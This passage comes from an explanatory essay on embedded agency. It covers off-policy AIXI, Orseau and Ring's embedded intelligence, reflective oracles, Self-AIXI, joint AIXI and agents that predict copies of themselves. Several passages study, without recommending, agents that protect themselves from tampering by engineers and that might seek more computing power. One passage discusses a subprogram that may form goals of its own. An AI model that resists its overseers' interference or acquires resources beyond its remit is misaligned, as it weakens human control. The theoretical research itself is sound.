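Soares gave a less dramatic example of the same weakness. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, and he argued that AIXItl wouldn't spend resources to shield its memory from them. AIXItl evaluates its programs on the assumption that each future choice will follow from an accurate record of the past, and on that assumption a shield would use resources without bringing any benefit.

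Interference with an agent's computer can make the agent do things it would never have chosen. The basic definition of AIXI doesn't cover what it should do next. The obvious extension has AIXI accept the recorded actions and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the rules of the game. If engineers used electrodes to make AIXI act strangely, it would likewise learn nothing about the connection between its computer and its actions.

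Wyeth's alternative is called off-policy AIXI because it deals with histories that depart from AIXI's own policy. It ignores the record of its actions and uses the percepts it has received to work out what AIXI would have done in each cycle, starting with the first. It then treats these as its past actions. After t cycles, this takes roughly t times as long as the ordinary calculation.

The agent can now notice tampering. Suppose it works out that it would have moved its left arm, but its camera showed the right arm moving. It has to attribute the difference to something in the environment, and the best explanation may be that people were interfering with a certain computer. Engineers could demonstrate such interference harmlessly before giving the robot any dangerous tools. Wyeth expects the agent to infer that crushing the computer could permanently interfere with its actions.

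In the anvil example, suppose each harmless tampering doubles the odds of H2, because H1 can explain the strange picture only as a camera fault. The odds start at 1 to 8. One tampering raises them to 1 to 4, so p is 0.2 and both choices are worth 6. A second raises them to 1 to 2, so p is 1/3. Dropping the anvil is then worth about 5.3, so the agent refrains. Ordinary AIXI would see the same tampering and still drop the anvil, because its record of its actions would match the picture.

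An agent like this might even conclude that physics determines all its actions and that its choices have no effect. Wyeth thinks this is unlikely. When nobody is interfering, the agent's calculated choices predict its movements perfectly, whereas predicting them from the physics of its circuits would be very difficult.

Wyeth also proved a theorem about off-policy AIXI for cases where a computable process changes its actions before they reach the environment. In these cases, off-policy AIXI receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI whose actions are unaltered but whose environment has the same changes built into its rules. The two therefore have the same expected reward. Since ordinary AIXI can already learn about environments of that kind, Wyeth concludes that off-policy AIXI handles such tampering optimally.

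The theorem doesn't prove that the agent will avoid the anvil. Wyeth argues for that informally, and the argument depends on the agent having had the right experiences first. The theorem also assumes that the agent remembers its percepts correctly and can still recalculate its choices, so it doesn't cover a cosmic ray that corrupts those memories.

A real machine could only approximate the calculation. If it later had more computing power, it might work out a better choice for some past cycle and mistake its own earlier error for tampering. Wyeth suggested that this could be useful, because the machine might conclude that more computing power reduces tampering and try to acquire it. He couldn't prove that any approximation would behave this way. A commenter added that a machine may find it fairly easy to predict the effects of damage but much harder to predict what it would do after becoming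 far more intelligent. Wyeth agreed this was possible, and called it an open problem whether his version of AIXI could seek more computing power.

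## Theories of agents that are part of their world

Off-policy AIXI can detect tampering with its machine, but its calculation still takes place outside the world. In 2014 Soares referred readers to a model that places the calculation inside the world, from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In this model, the environment stores and runs the agent, and can rewrite it.

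### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring removed the Cartesian boundary in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines what that program actually is, but a separate machine of unlimited power still runs it. They then dropped the separate machine, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the world gives it. The result is a short formula:

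$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})]$$

- $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, which can be at most $l$ bits long. $\pi_t$ is whatever the world has turned it into by step $t$.
- $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, based on everything so far. It stands for the world, or for the designers' best estimate of it.
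- $u$ scores the history from 0 to 1, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much step $t$ counts.

The formula has no separate actions or percepts. The only choice in it is $\pi_1$, which the programmers make before anything happens.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules switch cells on and off. The agent is a square of cells, and it scores 1 for every step that a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. It may have to learn to dodge gliders, although the formula has no term for learning.

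This approach gives the right answer in both of Soares's games. In the Precommitment game, $\pi_1$ is everything in Rob's registers, so a program that arranges them as Omega requires scores higher than AIXItl. In HeatingUp, a program that runs cool scores higher than one that runs hot. The formula also avoids a puzzle about self-reference, which is that an agent changes its world by calculating what its calculations will do. Orseau and Ring rank the programs from outside, and the best one may or may not reason about itself.

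Critics of the theory object to its ranking of programs from outside. *Embedded Agency* objects that it defines intelligence through a kind of superintelligent designer, who stands outside reality and picks an agent to put in it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the theory seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, similarly objects that the designers have to supply $\rho$, which already contains their beliefs about the world, so the formula explains little about how an agent inside the world should form beliefs.

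Orseau and Ring admitted that they lacked insight into $\rho$, though one of their own observations shows how much depends on it. Once the environment contains the agent's code, every agent has some environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. No learner can do well in all such worlds, so a useful theory has to specify which worlds matter.

### From the two games to a research agenda

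Soares's 2015 report reused one of his games in a simpler form. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent gets 1 for taking a single prize, 10 for cracking the box while staying cool, and 0 for overheating.

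This version has no Omega, so nobody can object that a sensible opponent would follow a different rule. Whether a clever agent could crack the box without overheating depends on its hardware, which the Legg-Hutter score leaves out. Soares used the game to raise a question about counterfactuals, claims about what would happen if things were different. If an agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic world, what does it mean to ask what would happen if it did something it won't do?

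Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, center *Embedded Agency* on this kind of question. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about his own brain. AIXI is their formal model of Alexei. Emmy lives inside her world. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than the world she wants to understand, can examine and improve herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

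Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping subproblems. Most of Soares's complaints fit under one of them:

| Subproblem | What Emmy has to do | Soares's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Compare actions when her own choice is just another fact about the world | Omega and the thermometer respond to the agent's code or heat as well as its actions |
| Embedded world-models | Learn about a world that is larger than she is and contains her | A predictor with limited computing time gives its own existence a probability of zero |
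| Robust delegation | Build, or become, a more capable agent that keeps her goals | If AIXItl rewrites its program, nothing guarantees that the new program will learn; a self-improving AI must keep its goals stable |
| Subsystem alignment | Keep her own parts from working against her | None |

One problem in subsystem alignment is that a search through a large space of programs might find one with goals of its own. AIXItl performs such a search every time it acts, but Soares was worried about other problems.

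The documented connection between Soares's 2014 post and *Embedded Agency* is indirect. *Embedded Agency* cites his 2015 report but not the post. Demski and Garrabrant say that their research directions are largely a reworking of Agent Foundations, an earlier MIRI agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. They present these directions as puzzles about how agency works, and they don't predict that a real AI will fail because it is bad at counterfactuals.

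The five-and-ten problem shows why decision theory is hard for Emmy. An agent that knows its own code can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Suppose the agent proves that if it takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets nothing. It then takes the 5 and gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the agent can prove the statement, the statement is true. The agent can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

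AIXI can't make this mistake, because its actions are free inputs to the environment programs. A version of AIXI that is part of its world needs another way to compare actions.

### Letting AIXI's hypotheses contain AIXI

Several researchers have tried to bring AIXI inside its world while keeping most of Hutter's mathematics. Their first obstacle is the missing grain of truth. *Embedded Agency* explains that an agent without this grain of truth will still predict nearly as well as any hypothesis it considers, but its beliefs may oscillate forever, and the known theorems no longer guarantee that it will act well.

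*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem when two agents are learning about each other. Suppose each agent has a list of strategies that the other might use, and the first agent's best strategy isn't on the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, and the second agent's best strategy may then be one that is missing from the first agent's list. Adding that strategy can cause the same problem again. The agents need a list that already contains the best strategies of agents who use that list.

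In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to construct one using reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Unlike an ordinary oracle, a reflective oracle can answer such questions about machines that use the oracle itself, because it answers at random where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction.

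A machine can query the oracle about whether the machine itself is more likely to print 1 than 0, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always print 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the machine prints 1 half of the time. Neither number is then more likely, so neither answer is wrong.

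Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to build reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an algorithm can approximate reflective AIXI better the longer it runs. No one has shown this for ordinary AIXI. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

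In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed another variant, Self-AIXI, which drops the assumption that AIXI will make the best choice in every later cycle. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It searches for the best action only one step ahead and predicts its own behavior after that. However, it treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it learns nothing about the world from its own habits.

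Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI would do about as well by predicting its own behavior as by planning, except perhaps with some exotic sets of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproved this. For a suitable choice of the universal machine $U$, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never settles on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses. The proof builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, which keep an agent from trying the actions that would correct it. Looking any fixed number of steps ahead doesn't help. The paper's positive result is for agents that look further and further ahead as time passes.

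### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to have each hypothesis predict the agent's actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody analyzed it in detail until Wyeth and Hutter in 2025. They call the result joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about which world it is in. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses remain. Under the first, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time, and both buttons give a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses left 10% of the time, and neither button gives a reward. The choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, so ordinary AIXI would value both buttons at 0.5. For Joint AIXI, pressing left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and pressing right lowers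 it to 0.1, so it values the left button at 0.9 and the right at 0.1. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory, by contrast, counts only what an action brings about.

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on a very simple world, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the world copies the choice back as the reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, but joint AIXI can fail to learn it. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reward does not converge to 1, however long the world keeps copying. This happens because its hypotheses must account for the actions as well as the rewards. No program can print these action sequences, so the hopeless task of predicting them interferes with learning the simple rule for the rewards.

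A small change to the mathematics fixes this. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing, so the change is to rescale them to add up to one. If joint AIXI gives the correct copy 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, the rescaled figures are about 0.98 and 0.02. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version eventually predicts every deterministic computable world correctly, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never end. They think it probably can't learn worlds that involve chance, but this is still an open problem.

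Together, the two theorems show that the missing probability was on there being no next percept, not on the wrong copy, since rescaling alone makes the prediction right. In Martin and colleagues' terms, joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to its imminent death.

The failure may never arise in practice, because Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, while a real joint AIXI would choose its own. In the copying world, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. A short program can print an endless row of ones, so an agent that followed this policy would learn the rule. But joint AIXI is incomputable, so it might still produce one of the bad sequences. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

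### Universes that contain the agent

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues at Google, with Hutter as a coauthor, published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which combines several of these ideas. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy, its environment and any other agents. Like joint AIXI, they predict their actions and percepts together, and their actions can count as evidence about the rest of the universe.

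To restore the grain of truth, the paper introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles. This predictor can consider universes in which other agents use the same predictor, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it exists. Two agents that use it can therefore learn to predict each other without getting stuck in an endless loop of predicting each other's predictions.

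Their main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an AI plays against an exact copy of itself. Take these payoffs, with the agent's own first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that treats the copy's move as independent of its own will defect, since defecting yields more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent treats its own move as evidence about the copy's. If it thinks the copy will match its move with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7 (about 0.71). With an exact copy, q is 1, so both cooperate and get 3 each instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected.

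The agent can form such a belief without reading the other's code, because the Solomonoff prior already gives more weight to universes with similar agents. Such universes are simpler to describe. If two agents each need a 1,000-bit program, a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits to describe, but one with two copies of the same agent takes only a little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior links agents to their environments in this way for every choice of $U$.

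According to causal decision theory, the embedded agent is making a mistake, because its choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning as the rational choice for agents that are part of their world. They also prove that their agents end up close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent tries, and Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that the agents respond to how similar they really are.

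### How much the 2026 verdict covers

Genewein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that this framework had addressed two problems with AIXI, which can't consider itself or other AIXIs as part of its environment. Hutter co-wrote both papers, and Orseau and Wyeth also co-wrote the 2026 report. The claim is fair if the problem is what an agent can include in its hypotheses. The new agents can represent themselves and one another, and the proofs that require a grain of truth apply to them.

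The new framework does not address the problem in Soares's games. It still defines a policy as a rule that turns a history into an action, and the environment still responds to histories and actions. Two programs that choose the same actions are therefore interchangeable, and the framework contains no registers for Omega to inspect. If one of these agents ran on Rob's computer with AIXItl's wiring, it would have no way to rearrange the registers either.

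The framework doesn't limit computing power. Its universal agents consult an oracle that no physical computer could provide. Meulemans and colleagues describe these agents as idealized but see a similarity to current AI systems, since a language model acting as an agent also predicts its own actions and the world's responses in one stream. However, a theory of agents with an oracle can't account for when thinking less would be better, which is the whole difficulty in HeatingUp. Genewein and colleagues list AIXI's incomputability as a separate problem and say that turning the theory into practical algorithms remains hard.

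The framework goes further in representing damage to the agent. A universe can include a rule that changes the agent's actions after some event, so an agent could represent a blow to its computer as something that alters its later behavior. But it would still need evidence, and in the anvil example it would have no more than AIXI does.

Self-modification raises a similar difficulty. These agents can expect their behavior to change as they learn, because a universe describes how they learn. But the convergence theorems apply only to agents that run the same algorithm forever. If an anvil or the agent itself replaced that algorithm, the theorems would guarantee nothing about the new program.
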